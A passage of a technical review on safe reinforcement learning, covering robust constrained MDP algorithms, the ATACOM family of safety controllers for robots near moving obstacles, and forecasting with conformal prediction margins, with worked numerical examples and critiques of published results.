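Epigraph methods avoid multipliers. They choose a target reward y and test whether any policy can reach y while satisfying the constraints. If so, they raise the target, and otherwise they lower it. They are named after the epigraph of a function, which is the set of points on or above its graph.

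In the machine example, the answer is yes for targets of 1 and 1.5, no for 1.75 and yes for 1.625. Further halving of the interval leads to 1.7, the best reward available to a single compliant policy. To test a target, the method minimises the largest shortfall:

max{ y − worst-case reward, 1/9 − worst-case utility }

A value of zero or less means that the target is achievable.

*Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) uses the epigraph form because Lagrangian training can fail even when the right multiplier is known. A policy change that improves reward under the worst model for reward may increase cost under a different model. The two gradients can then cancel, which stops training at a poor policy. At each step, the paper's algorithm, EpiRC-PGS, follows only the gradient for the largest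 shortfall.

The original EpiRC-PGS paper claimed that the algorithm always finds a nearly optimal policy, but an erratum now states that this result is incorrect. The conversion to a target reward is still valid, but the proof that gradient steps minimise the largest shortfall was wrong. If those steps stop before reaching the minimum, the search may reject a target that some policy could reach.

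Kitamura and colleagues (2026) give a counterexample with three states, two actions and two models. One policy has a worst-case cost of 0.505, while another has a cost of 0.1. Every small change to the first policy raises its worst-case cost, because a change that lowers the cost under one model raises it by more under the other. Gradient steps that start from the first policy therefore never get far from it.

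The same paper proves that even deciding whether a robust CMDP has a compliant policy can be NP-hard, including when the set of models is rectangular. The proof translates a logic problem into a robust CMDP with one constraint per clause, so it applies to problems with many constraints and does not settle whether problems with a single budget are also hard.

Gradient methods have a guarantee if each policy has a unique worst-case model, or if one worst-case model gives the highest cost for every action. A robust CMDP may meet neither condition. When reward and cost have equally large shortfalls but different worst-case models, reducing the two shortfalls can require opposite changes to the policy.

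In experiments on randomly generated problems with five constraints, EpiRC-PGS still quickly found compliant policies with low cost in all three settings, with results averaged over ten runs. The Lagrangian method failed to find a compliant policy in one robust setting, and averaging its policies failed in another.

Other methods remove the repeated search for a target. The 2025 paper by Ganguly and colleagues treats the objective as a cost to minimise and proposes a method called RNPG, which solves a single problem:

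minimise max{ objective cost / λ, largest constraint violation }

If the objective cost is at most H, any compliant policy scores at most H/λ. The lowest-scoring policy therefore cannot exceed a budget by more than H/λ. On four small problems, RNPG took between one-sixth and about half as long as EpiRC-PGS.

The paper also claims that RNPG reaches a nearly optimal policy within a number of iterations proportional to 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error. The hardness result casts doubt on this claim in general, because the guarantee would give an efficient solution to an NP-hard problem if each iteration takes little compute and the hidden constants are not enormous.

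Ma and colleagues make a more limited claim for their algorithm, RRPO. It reduces a constraint violation whenever there is one, improves reward otherwise, and stores the best compliant policy so far. Their bound includes an error term that is proportional to the size of the set of models and does not shrink with more training. They added this term after a public review pointed out a mistake in the original proof. The guarantee is therefore most useful when the designer already knows the environment fairly accurately.

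### Learning the dynamics while facing an opponent

Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh's algorithm, RHC-UCRL (April 2026), applies a rectified penalty when the dynamics are unknown. The next state is:

s′ = f(s, a, ā) + noise

The agent chooses a and the opponent chooses ā. The algorithm has to learn f, but it knows how to calculate the reward and the safety utility. For a required utility b, the penalised reward is:

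J_r − λ max(0, b − J_u)

Training repeats four steps:

1. Fit a model to the transitions seen so far. For every state and pair of moves, the model predicts the next state and a range of possible error.
2. Choose the agent's policy with the highest penalised reward against the worst opponent, assuming that any error within the range favours the agent.
3. Choose the opponent's policy that most reduces the penalised reward of that agent, assuming that any error works against the agent.
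4. Run an episode with both policies and add the new transitions to the data.

The optimistic assumption in step 2 leads the agent to try actions whose effects are uncertain, and the results improve the model. The pessimistic assumption in step 3 directs the opponent towards outcomes that might be dangerous. As the ranges narrow, the two predictions converge, but more data cannot remove random noise.

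Ganguly and colleagues measure progress over T episodes by regret and violation. Regret is the total gap in worst-case reward between the best compliant policy and the policy used in each episode. Violation is the total shortfall in utility below the requirement, with any surplus counted as zero. If the utility alternates between 0.1 above and 0.1 below the requirement for ten episodes, the total violation is 0.5, even though the average utility meets the requirement exactly.

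The bounds, leaving out constant factors, are:

regret ≤ (L_r + λL_u) β^H C^H H^1.5 √(TΓ)

violation ≤ L_u β^H C^H (1 + α) H^1.5 √(TΓ)

H is the number of steps in an episode, β sets the width of the error range, and Γ measures how hard the dynamics are to learn. L_r and L_u limit how quickly reward and utility can change with the state and actions. The term α accounts for the violation that a finite penalty still allows. If total regret and total violation both grow more slowly than T, their averages per episode approach zero.

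A larger penalty weight λ reduces the allowed constraint violation but increases the regret bound. The proof sets λ = T^κ, with κ between 0 and 0.5. Leaving aside β and Γ, the regret bound then grows like T^(0.5+κ). The violation allowed per episode is proportional to 1/λ, so the total allowed violation grows like T^(1−κ). At κ = 0.25, both grow like T^0.75, so halving either per-episode average takes 16 times as many episodes. The paper's condition for slow growth, that β^H √Γ must grow more slowly than √T, leaves out the factor of λ in the regret bound. For that bound to grow more slowly than T, T^κ β^H √Γ must grow more slowly than √T, which is a stricter condition.

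### What the bounds and experiments leave open

The constants can be enormous. C is (1 + L_f + 2L_σ) √(1 + L_π² + L_π̄²), where each L limits how quickly the dynamics, the model's uncertainty or one of the policies can change. If L_σ is zero and the others are 1, C is about 3.46, so C^H is about 250,000 for a 10-step episode and 62 billion for a 20-step episode. The bounds therefore describe long-run behavior but give little idea of how many episodes a real system would need.

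The proof also assumes that the error ranges contain the true dynamics everywhere, with high probability. The experiments use an ensemble of neural networks, whose ranges may be too narrow where data is scarce. The dynamics must also be Lipschitz continuous, so a small change in the state or action can cause only a proportionate change in the next state. This assumption fits collisions poorly, because a difference of a few millimetres may decide whether a crash occurs.

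The violation bound is also limited to the opponent that the algorithm selects, whereas the original constraint must hold against every opponent. In the two-scenario example with a penalty weight of 1, the adversary selects A and the measured violation is zero, even though the policy violates the constraint in B. Increasing λ reduces this problem if the search for an opponent is exact, but a neural network may miss the worst opponent.

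The experiments use fixed penalty weights chosen by hand. In the first task, the agent balances a pole on a cart while an opponent disturbs the cart's speed and the pole's rotation. The cost is the cart's distance from the centre, with a budget of 30. RHC-UCRL earned a reward close to 500 after about 4,000 episodes and kept its cost below the budget. RH-UCRL, an earlier method with no constraint, earned slightly less reward and exceeded the budget persistently after about 1,000 episodes. The penalty weight was 30, so if reward and cost enter the penalty on these scales, the opponent could fall short of the largest violation by up to 500/30, or about 17 units.

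In the second task, the agent must keep a pendulum upright and incurs a cost of 1 whenever its height falls below 0.7. With a penalty weight of 50, RHC-UCRL kept its cost within the limit, while RH-UCRL earned more reward but violated the constraint throughout the evaluation. The penalty therefore changes behaviour, but RH-UCRL is a weak comparison because it is not designed to satisfy the constraint. Ganguly and colleagues left out the robust CMDP methods because those address model uncertainty rather than an explicit opponent.

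Training also requires control over the opponent, because the algorithm chooses the moves of both sides. This is possible in a simulator, but a designer cannot tell real drivers when to block a merge. The range of moves that the simulated drivers can make therefore limits how reliable the learned policy is.

In 2023, Li, Hu and colleagues trained agents against adversaries under state-wise constraints. Ganguly and colleagues later wrote that they believe theirs is the first work on safety-constrained reinforcement learning with explicit adversarial dynamics, which is too broad a claim. Unlike the 2023 work, theirs learns unknown dynamics with bounds on regret and violation, and it constrains the expected total utility of an episode.

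The form of the constraint matters more for safety than the type of adversary. If a reservoir operator requires an expected 95 overflow-free days out of 100, a policy can overflow on five days and still comply, even against the worst adversary. A state-wise constraint permits no overflow. RHC-UCRL could only come close to meeting a requirement of 100 overflow-free days, because its bound allows some violation at any finite penalty.

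## Correcting actions for the motion of uncontrolled variables

A policy can meet a cost budget against the worst opponent and still hit a particular pedestrian. To avoid that collision, the agent must adjust its action as the pedestrian moves. The one-step projection described earlier makes this kind of adjustment. Its term b is the change in the constraint value without any control, and part of that change comes from the motion of the uncontrolled variables. A controller that measures this motion can offset its effect on the constraint if the agent's actions are strong enough.

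### How fast the constraint value changes

Suppose that the controlled variables move according to

q̇ = f(q) + G(q)u

where the dot means a rate of change. The function f gives the motion without any control, and G converts the control u into motion. By the chain rule, the constraint value then changes at the rate

dk/dt = J_q G(q) u + J_q f(q) + J_z ż

J_q and J_z are the derivatives of k with respect to q and z. The agent controls only the first term. The other two terms make up the drift, ψ = J_q f(q) + J_z ż. J_q f(q) comes from the agent's own dynamics, such as gravity pulling on a robot arm, and J_z ż comes from the motion of z. Over a short time step Δt, b in the one-step projection is roughly ψΔt.

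Consider a robot at position q on a line, with an obstacle ahead of it at z. They must stay at least 1 unit apart, so k = 1 − (z − q). The robot sets its own velocity u, and the obstacle approaches at 0.5 units per second, so ż = −0.5. This gives:

dk/dt = u + 0.5

At the boundary, where k = 0, the constraint value must not rise, so the robot has to retreat at 0.5 or faster. If its top speed is 0.3, k rises by at least 0.2 per second, and no correction can prevent a violation.

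A larger initial gap gives the slow robot more time, but no gap is large enough if the obstacle never stops approaching. If the obstacle approaches for ten seconds, the robot needs an initial gap of at least 3 units and must retreat at full speed throughout.

### How ATACOM constructs a safe action

ATACOM, short for Acting on the Tangent Space of the Constraint Manifold, is the air-hockey controller that Liu and colleagues introduced in 2021. It converts any command from a learning policy into an action that respects the constraints. The 2024 version by Liu and colleagues first adds a slack variable μ ≥ 0 to each constraint, which turns the inequality k ≤ 0 into an equation:

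c = k(q, z) + μ = 0

While this equation holds, k cannot be positive, and μ equals the safety margin. The points that satisfy the equation form a surface called the constraint manifold. Robohub compares the next step to motion on a sphere, where a point stays on the surface if its velocity is always tangent to it. ATACOM similarly allows only motion along the constraint manifold.

The slack changes at the rate α(μ)u_μ, where u_μ is a virtual control that exists only inside the controller. The function α increases with μ and is zero when μ is zero, so the slack shrinks ever more slowly as it runs out. To keep c constant, the real and virtual controls must satisfy:

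ψ + J_q G u + α(μ)u_μ = 0

The controller adds up three terms:

- Drift compensation is the smallest pair of controls that cancels ψ.
- Contraction reduces any existing violation, at a speed that depends on a gain κ.
- The tangential term is the policy's command, which the controller scales so that it moves the system only along the surface.

For the robot on the line, with a policy command a, the result is:

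u = −ψ / (1 + α²) − κc / (1 + α²) + αa / √(1 + α²)

Suppose that α(μ) = μ and that the policy keeps commanding the robot to drive towards the obstacle at a velocity of 0.5. A negative velocity means that the robot is moving away from the obstacle.

| Safety margin | Drift compensation | Policy's command after scaling | Robot's velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.05 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| 1 | −0.25 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
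| 0.5 | −0.40 | 0.22 | −0.18 |
| 0 | −0.50 | 0 | −0.50 |

Far from the boundary, the robot mostly follows the policy, and the approaching obstacle uses up some of the margin. At the boundary, no margin is left, so the controller cancels the whole drift and the policy's command has no effect. The contraction term is zero throughout the table because c = 0 in every safe state. If the gap had shrunk to 0.9, with κ = 1 the robot would retreat at 0.6 instead of 0.5, and the gap would start to widen again.

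The choice of α determines how early the controller intervenes. In a test with one fixed obstacle and 25 training runs per setting, the robot never hit the obstacle during training. It learned better when α rose steeply, because the controller then changed the robot's commands less. But a steep α makes the correction change abruptly near the boundary, so the controller has to run more often.

Sometimes the drift helps satisfy the constraint. If the obstacle moves away at 0.5, then ψ = −0.5, and the formula above would make a robot at the boundary follow it at 0.5. Drift clipping prevents this by replacing ψ with max(ψ, 0). In a simulation by Liu and colleagues, a robot without drift clipping followed a passing obstacle, while one with clipping soon returned to its original course.

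### Extending the method to uncontrolled variables

The original method had no J_z ż term. According to Robohub's 2021 article on the method, the only requirement is that the constraint "must depend only on controllable variables", which rules out constraints such as keeping a distance from a moving person. Liu and colleagues added the missing term in 2022, and the 2024 paper added a stability analysis.

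The extended version needs a model of how q moves, but for z it needs only the current velocity, which the robot can measure or estimate. This makes the method practical around people, whose movements are hard to model, but the correction does not account for where they will go next.

The method also needs the derivatives of k, which have no simple formula when the obstacle is a human body. The 2022 version uses a neural network that estimates the distance from any point to a body in a given pose. The network's derivatives supply J_q and J_z.

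If the robot misjudges the obstacle's velocity, the contraction term limits the constraint violation. Suppose the estimated drift is too low by e. At the boundary, the constraint value k then changes at the rate e − κk, so it settles at e/κ. If the robot ignored the obstacle's speed of 0.5, the gap would settle at 0.5 instead of 1 with κ = 1, and at 0.9 with κ = 5.

Liu and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for bounded disturbances, with a limit on the violation that shrinks as κ grows. They assume that the robot can carry out any action the controller commands and that time is continuous. A digital controller updates its action at intervals, so it may overshoot if κ is very large.

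### When no action can compensate

ATACOM requires that the controls can influence every active constraint independently. A constraint is active when its value is exactly zero. Let J_G be the matrix with one row, J_q G, for each active constraint. The condition is:

rank(J_G) = number of active constraints

The rank is the number of independent rows, and it cannot exceed the number of controls. A robot with two controls can therefore meet the condition for at most two active constraints at a time.

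The robot on the line has one control. With only the obstacle constraint active, J_G is the single number 1, so the condition holds. A wall behind the robot adds a second constraint, that q must not fall below 0. When the robot is against the wall and the obstacle is 1 unit away, both constraints are active, and the rows of J_G are 1 and −1. The rank is still 1, but there are now two constraints, so the condition fails. The robot would have to retreat at 0.5 to satisfy the obstacle constraint, but any retreat would violate the wall constraint.

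If k depends only on z, J_q is zero, so the row J_q G has rank 0 where the condition requires 1. The control also drops out of the rate of change, leaving dk/dt = J_z ż. Away from the boundary, ATACOM's equation still has a solution because the slack can absorb the drift, but the margin is shrinking and the robot cannot stop it.

The condition can also fail for a constraint that the agent does influence, if the influence takes time. A car's brakes change its speed immediately but its position only later, so J_q G is zero for a limit on position. The 2024 paper solves this by constraining position and speed together. In its simplest form, the new constraint is

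ρk + dk/dt ≤ 0

where ρ is a positive constant. If k is minus the distance to a stationary pedestrian, the car's speed may be at most ρ times that distance. A car at 15 metres per second with ρ = 0.4 starts to brake 37.5 metres away, at 6 metres per second squared. With ρ = 1 it starts only 15 metres away and needs 15 metres per second squared, about twice what the brakes in the earlier example could deliver. If the pedestrian is moving, the drift of the new constraint includes the pedestrian's acceleration, which is harder to estimate than velocity.

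Meeting the rank condition does not guarantee safety, because the condition does not account for limits on the controls. The robot with a top speed of 0.3 meets the condition but cannot escape.

Liu and colleagues saw the effect of such limits in simulated air hockey when they gave the controller incorrect values for the robot's maximum speed. Overestimates generally led to more violations than underestimates, because the robot could not carry out some of the resulting commands. With the correct value, 0.1% of training episodes contained a violation, mainly because the controller ran only 50 times a second and the robot did not follow its commands exactly.

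### Control barrier functions

Control barrier functions, introduced earlier for discrete steps, also have a continuous-time form. The function h is a control barrier function if, in every state, some permitted control achieves

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The margin may shrink quickly while it is large, but must stop shrinking when it reaches zero. As before, the safety filter chooses the control closest to the policy's command that meets the condition.

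For the robot on the line, with α(h) = h, the condition is u ≤ h − 0.5. If the policy again commands a velocity of 0.5, the filter leaves it unchanged at margins of 3 and 1, but lowers it to 0 at a margin of 0.5 and to −0.5 at the boundary. ATACOM requires the same retreat at the boundary, but it also changes the command at larger margins.

With a top speed of 0.3, the robot cannot satisfy the condition once the margin is below 0.2, so h = −k is not a valid barrier function. A valid one would have to account for the robot's speed limit and the obstacle's future motion. Learning a barrier function against an adversary is one way to attempt this.

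When no control satisfies the condition, the filter's optimisation problem has no solution. ATACOM still produces the action that comes closest to cancelling the drift. This action may reduce the violation but cannot prevent it.

Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on a simulated drone that followed a moving target between fixed walls. ATACOM was safer and more robust to random disturbances. They explain that the barrier method changes an action only after a violation, but this can be true only if the violation is of the barrier condition rather than the safety constraint. In the example above, the filter intervenes at a margin of 0.5, while the robot is still at a safe distance. A different choice of α might therefore have narrowed the gap. ATACOM also took less time to compute, saving about seven minutes in a five-hour training run.

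### A test with moving obstacles

The 2024 paper tests the separable-state version on a simulated robot that has to reach a target among two, six or ten moving obstacles. A simple hand-written policy drives the robot straight towards the target, so the test measures ATACOM's corrections without any learning. An episode succeeds if the robot reaches the target in time without a collision.

The controller received the obstacles' exact velocities, estimated them from changes in noisy position readings, or treated the obstacles as stationary. Each setting ran for 1,000 episodes. When the obstacles moved in circles, the success rates were:

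| Obstacles' top speed, relative to the robot's | Number of obstacles | Exact velocity | Estimated velocity | Velocity ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| 50% | 10 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| 100% | 2 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 100% | 10 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| 150% | 2 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| 150% | 10 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.24 |

With ten fast obstacles, ignoring their velocity reduced the success rate from 0.87 to 0.24. Estimating velocity recovered about half of this loss. Such estimates are sensitive to noise because they divide a small change in position by a short time. The position noise had a standard deviation of 0.03 units. If the controller estimated velocity from consecutive readings taken 100 times per second, the velocity error would have a standard deviation of about 4.2 units per second. Smoothing the readings would reduce this error but delay the estimate.

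Even exact velocities did not prevent every failure. Fast obstacles could outrun the robot, as in the example with a top speed of 0.3. Liu and colleagues found that collisions occurred at equal speeds when several constraints were active and no available action satisfied them all. They suggest designing better constraints, for example with reachability analysis.

The success rates were higher, at 0.96, 0.80 and 0.46, when ten fast obstacles moved at random instead of in circles. Liu and colleagues do not explain the difference. It may be because a randomly moving obstacle soon changes direction, so the robot has to retreat from it for less time.

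A robot that corrects each step separately can still get trapped, as in Robohub's predator example. The obstacles in this test did not move in coordination, but ten of them could still surround the robot by chance.

### Learning a constraint on future violations

*Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) addresses this problem with a method called D-ATACOM, where D stands for "distributional". It replaces k with a learned estimate of all future violations. For a policy π and a starting state s, the feasibility value function is:

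V_F(s) = E[ Σ γᵗ max(k(sₜ), 0) ]

Safe steps add nothing to this sum, and each violation adds its size, with later ones counting for less. If V_F is zero, the policy practically never violates the constraint from that state on.

Suppose the obstacle approaches the slow robot for four seconds and then stops. The gap starts at 1.4, so k = −0.4, and the robot retreats at full speed. At the end of each of the next six seconds, k is −0.2, 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.1 and −0.2. With γ = 0.9 per second, V_F is about 0.47 at the start, even though the robot is still 0.4 units from violating the constraint. The agent would therefore get an earlier warning from a constraint on V_F than from a constraint on k.

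The average can hide a small chance of a very bad outcome. D-ATACOM therefore learns a mean m and a standard deviation σ for the total future violation, which it assumes to be Gaussian. It then limits the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over a chosen share of the worst outcomes. If m = 0.2 and σ = 0.3, the results are:

| Share of worst outcomes | Formula | CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | m + 1.75σ | 0.73 |
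| 50% | m + 0.80σ | 0.44 |
| 90% | m + 0.19σ | 0.26 |

These figures use the standard Gaussian formula. The equation in the paper has the variance in place of σ, which may be a misprint.

The constraint is CVaR ≤ δ. Setting δ to zero would not work, because the network's predicted mean is always slightly positive and the agent would have almost no room to explore. D-ATACOM instead adjusts δ after each episode, moving it towards:

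CVaR − (observed cost − cost budget)

If the predicted CVaR is 3, the observed cost is 4 and the budget is 1, δ moves towards 0 and the agent becomes more cautious. If the observed cost is 0.5 instead, δ moves towards 3.5.

Learning the constraint and the policy together causes two further problems. First, as the constraint changes, ATACOM converts the same policy command into different actions, so earlier estimates of the command's reward become misleading. D-ATACOM avoids this by estimating the reward of the final action instead. Second, as the agent becomes safer, recent data contains fewer violations, so the network could forget what led to them. D-ATACOM keeps past violations in a separate memory and includes some in every training batch.

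### How D-ATACOM performed

The paper compares D-ATACOM with Lagrangian methods and others on three simulated tasks, with 25 training runs each. Only the navigation task has an uncontrolled variable in its constraint. There, a wheeled robot has to reach a goal without hitting a second robot, which drives to random places while waving its arm. The agent observes the position and velocity of the second robot's base and hand, but not its joints.

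D-ATACOM was clearly the safest method on this task and also performed best. It was the only one that learned to steer out of the other robot's way. The paper credits much of this to ATACOM itself, which uses the other robot's velocity to react in advance, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of learning to predict future violations. The test also covered only exogenous motion, because the other robot did not react to the agent.

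In the second task, a cart had to move to a target while keeping a pole upright. D-ATACOM learned faster than the other safe methods with small violations, but it used a cost budget of 40, while theirs was 5. With a budget of 5 or less, D-ATACOM only balanced the pole at the starting point. No policy that moved to the target could meet the budget, so δ fell towards zero and prevented the cart from moving. An impossible budget had less effect on a Lagrangian method in the same test, because a high multiplier penalises violations heavily but does not forbid them. The paper suggests that D-ATACOM's response is preferable where safety is critical.

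The third task was air hockey with a three-jointed arm. D-ATACOM was safer than the Lagrangian methods but learned more slowly and scored less, partly because it did not hit the puck hard when the puck was close to the table's edge. The task also showed the danger of a poorly designed constraint. Ordinary ATACOM with a constraint that did not account for future motion had about as many violations as an agent with no safety method.

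The tail measure may have contributed little to these results. After tuning, the accepted risk was 0.9 for the cart and air hockey and 0.5 for navigation. By the paper's definition, a value of 0.9 means averaging over the worst 90% of outcomes, which is close to the ordinary mean. In a separate navigation test with a fixed δ, behavior was safer at lower accepted risk. But when D-ATACOM adjusts δ during training, the adjustment can offset most of this effect.

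### Leaving safe commands unchanged

Near a boundary, ATACOM weakens commands to move away as well as commands to move closer. In the example with an approaching obstacle, a policy command to retreat at 0.5 shrinks to 0.22 at a margin of 0.5 and to zero at the boundary. At the boundary, drift compensation still makes the robot retreat, but the policy cannot make it retreat faster.

Magliano, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, remove this restriction. Their method, ATACOM-DC, follows four steps:

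1. Compensate for the drift.
2. Take the policy's command.
3. Calculate whether the command would raise or lower each constraint value.
4. Apply ATACOM's scaling only for the constraints whose value would rise.

The retreat command of −0.5 therefore stays at full strength. Magliano and colleagues argue that the original safety guarantee still holds, because the method changes only how it treats safe commands. The guarantee assumes a perfect model and a robot that can always compensate for the drift, so it does not cover the robot with a top speed of 0.3.

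They tested the method on two air-hockey robots and a drone in simulation, with 15 training runs per experiment. Agents learned faster than with the original ATACOM and generally performed better at the end of training. Violations were close to zero with both methods, although ATACOM-DC sometimes had more at the start of training. Magliano and colleagues added directional constraints to D-ATACOM, which improved learning for an air-hockey arm with velocity control but had no clear effect for one with acceleration control.

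The puck and the drone's target moved, but these constraints covered only the robot's own state and fixed objects. The results are good evidence that the method speeds up exploration, but they do not show how it performs when z causes drift.

### When the learned value depends on the policy

For the arm with velocity control, Magliano and colleagues also tried learning k directly instead of the feasibility value. Once they had fixed δ and removed an initial period of unrestricted exploration, this version learned faster and more safely than all the others. It worked because the arm can stop or reverse immediately, so a constraint on its current position is enough. A robot that is slower than an obstacle still needs an estimate of future violations.

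That estimate describes the current policy, which may be far from the safest one. In the slow robot example, the gap is again 1.8 and the obstacle approaches for four seconds. If the robot retreats at once, k rises from −0.8 to exactly 0, so V_F = 0. If its current policy waits two seconds before retreating, k reaches 0.6 and V_F is about 1.02. The starting state is safe, but the learned value classifies it as unsafe because the policy reacts too late.

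The robust safe set avoids this error because its value function assumes the best available action in every state. D-ATACOM may instead keep the agent away from states it could learn to handle, so the agent collects little data there to correct the estimate. In the air-hockey task, the learned constraint remained inaccurate in the corners of the table, where the policy performed poorly. Starting with a high δ reduces this problem by letting the agent explore more, but causes more violations early in training.

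The opposite error is more dangerous. If a new policy waits longer before retreating, V_F may stay near zero until the agent has collided often enough to correct it. The paper gives this need for unsafe experience as one reason that training directly on real robots is difficult.

The estimate also depends on how the uncontrolled variables behaved during training. It averages over that behavior, or over the worst part of it if the designer uses CVaR, whereas the robust safe set accounts for every permitted disturbance. In the navigation task, a value near zero would mean that the agent can avoid a robot that does not react to it, but a robot that turned to follow the agent could still trap it from the same starting position.

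## Forecasting uncontrolled variables and allowing for error

The corrections in the previous section use an obstacle's current velocity but not its future path. With a forecast, the agent can act earlier, for example by lowering a reservoir before a storm arrives. But it has to learn the forecast from data and allow for forecast errors. Both tasks are easier when the uncontrolled variables are exogenous.

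### Learning exogenous variables by watching

In Maran and colleagues' partially controllable Markov decision process (PCMDP), z is exogenous, so z′ depends only on z, while q′ depends on q, z and the action. The model also assumes that the agent already knows how q changes, so the agent has to learn only P(z′ | z). A reservoir operator, for example, knows how inflow and releases change the level, but not how often a wet day follows a dry one.

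In an ordinary problem, the agent has to try each action in each state often enough to learn its effects. But no action affects the weather z, so the agent can learn P(z′ | z) by counting, without releasing water as an experiment. If wet days followed 30 of the 100 dry days on record, the estimate is 0.3.

The paper's model-based algorithm, ExAVI, updates these counts after each episode, combines them with the known model of q, and computes the best policy for the resulting model. Unlike UCBVI, a standard algorithm for general problems, ExAVI needs no exploration bonus. UCBVI estimates the transition probabilities for every combination of state and action, and adds a bonus to the value of rarely tried actions so that the agent explores them.

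The leading terms of the two bounds on regret, here the total reward lost over K episodes, are:

| Algorithm | Leading term |
|---|---|
| ExAVI | H² √(S_z K) |
| UCBVI | H² √(S_q S_z A K) |

H is the number of steps in an episode, S_q and S_z are the numbers of controlled and uncontrolled states, and A is the number of actions. The terms differ by a factor of √(S_q A). With 100 controlled states and 5 actions, that is √500, or about 22, ignoring constants and logarithms. Under the UCBVI bound, reaching the same average regret per episode therefore takes 500 times as many episodes. Both are upper bounds, so the difference in practice may be larger or smaller. Maran and colleagues also prove that for every algorithm there is some PCMDP in which its regret grows at least as fast as √(S_z K).

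Their other algorithm, ExAQ, learns values without a model of z. Ordinary Q-learning updates its estimate only for the state and action that occurred, whereas ExAQ uses each observed change in z to update the estimates for every q and every action. For example, after a day with an inflow of 12 units, it can calculate what would have happened from any starting level and with any release. This method would be wrong for a reactive variable, which might have changed differently after a different action.

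In the experiments, a taxi carried passengers across a five-by-five grid where traffic could block three places. ExAVI found the best policy within a few episodes, while UCBVI took thousands to do about as well. In a second task, an agent had to sell up to 100 shares while the price moved among 1,000 possible values. ExAQ converged within roughly 10 to 100 episodes, while Q-learning improved slowly throughout. PPO reached a similar return, but its training was unstable. Each result is an average over ten training runs.

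These comparisons favour the new algorithms, which were given the controlled dynamics while the others had to learn them. The taxi task is also a weak test of forecasting, because the simulator drew traffic independently at each step, so past traffic contained no information about future traffic. Maran and colleagues acknowledge that their methods need a finite table of states, known controlled dynamics and full observation of the exogenous variables.

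The paper's method maximises reward without a safety constraint, so we can only infer its value for constrained problems. A learned P(z′ | z) would let an agent calculate how likely a planned series of actions is to make k(q, z) positive. But constraints often depend on rare events, and an agent cannot encounter a rare storm sooner by exploring. If no extreme storm occurred in 100 independent episodes, the probability of one could still be as high as about 3% per episode, at 95% confidence. An error of that size may hardly affect the average reward but could exceed a strict limit on risk.

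### Limiting the probability of a violation

A chance constraint limits the probability of a violation to α:

P( k(qₜ, zₜ) ≤ 0 for every t from 1 to T ) ≥ 1 − α

With α = 0.1, at least 90% of runs must satisfy the constraint from start to finish. A CMDP budget can express the same limit if the cost is 1 for any run with a violation and 0 otherwise. The methods below try to meet the limit by planning around a forecast instead of adjusting a penalty weight on the cost.

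One approach is to learn the probabilities themselves. In *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) train neural networks to predict a range of next states, along with a barrier function h that is negative in unsafe states. At each step, the agent considers only plans in which the expected value of h after each action is at least κ times its current value. A theorem gives an upper bound on the probability that h becomes negative within a given number of steps.

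The limit can be loose. Suppose that h ranges from −1 to 1 and starts at 0.8, that κ = 0.9, and that random disturbances change h with a standard deviation of 0.05 per step. Over ten steps, an earlier theorem gives an upper limit of 73% on the probability of leaving the safe set, and the version by Kaypak and colleagues for Gaussian disturbances gives about 21%. The true probability may be far lower, but neither limit is low enough for a designer who needs one of 10%. The planner checks its condition against the learned model, so the theorem applies to the real system only if the condition holds there too.

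A forecast with a margin for error is simpler. Let ẑ be the predicted position of a pedestrian, and suppose that the true position z is within r of it. By the triangle inequality, the robot's distance from the pedestrian is then at least ‖q − ẑ‖ − r. To stay at least η away from the real pedestrian, the robot can therefore plan with a tightened constraint:

‖q − ẑ‖ ≥ η + r

For other constraints, the allowance depends on how quickly k changes with z. If an error of one unit in z changes k by at most L, the tightened constraint is k(q, ẑ) ≤ −Lr. In either case, the probability of a violation is at most the probability that the forecast error exceeds r.

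### Choosing the margin with conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets r from past forecast errors without assuming that they follow a Gaussian or any other particular distribution. It works with any forecasting model, including a bad one, but a bad model produces a large margin. The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the forecasting model on N examples that played no part in its training, and record the error in each.
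2. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. Set r to the error in position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.

With 99 examples and α = 0.1, the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90. If the 90th smallest error is 0.4 metres, a robot that must stay 1 metre from a person would plan to stay 1.4 metres from the person's predicted position.

*Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives a short proof. If the new error and the 99 old ones are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 errors is equally likely, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. Ignoring ties, it therefore has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest old error.

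This probability is an average over possible sets of examples, and the coverage from a particular set may be lower. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) gives a formula for how much coverage varies between sets. With 99 examples and α = 0.1, about one set in 20 produces a margin that covers at most 85% of new errors. A designer who cannot collect new examples before every run would need a larger margin or more data.

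A plan usually covers several steps, and the margin must hold at all of them. If a robot plans ten steps ahead and allows a 10% chance of error at each step, the chance of at least one error is about 65% if the errors are independent, and could be as high as 100% if they are not. The designer can keep this chance to at most 10%, however the errors are related, by allowing a 1% chance of error at each step. This works because the chance of at least one error cannot exceed the sum of the chances at each step.

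The smaller allowance, α = 0.01, needs more data. With 99 examples, the position is 100 × 0.99 = 99, so r is the largest recorded error. With 98 examples, the position still rounds up to 99, but there is no 99th error. Binny and Dixit's formula explicitly makes the margin infinite in this case, so no plan can satisfy the constraint.

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) avoids this split by recording only the largest error in each run. One margin then covers every step, and a total allowance of 10% requires only nine examples. The disadvantage is that the margin is wider than necessary for early steps, because forecasts usually get worse with time. If the typical error is 0.1 metres after one step and 1 metre after ten, the margin will be about 1 metre even for the first step.

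### When the agent changes what it is forecasting

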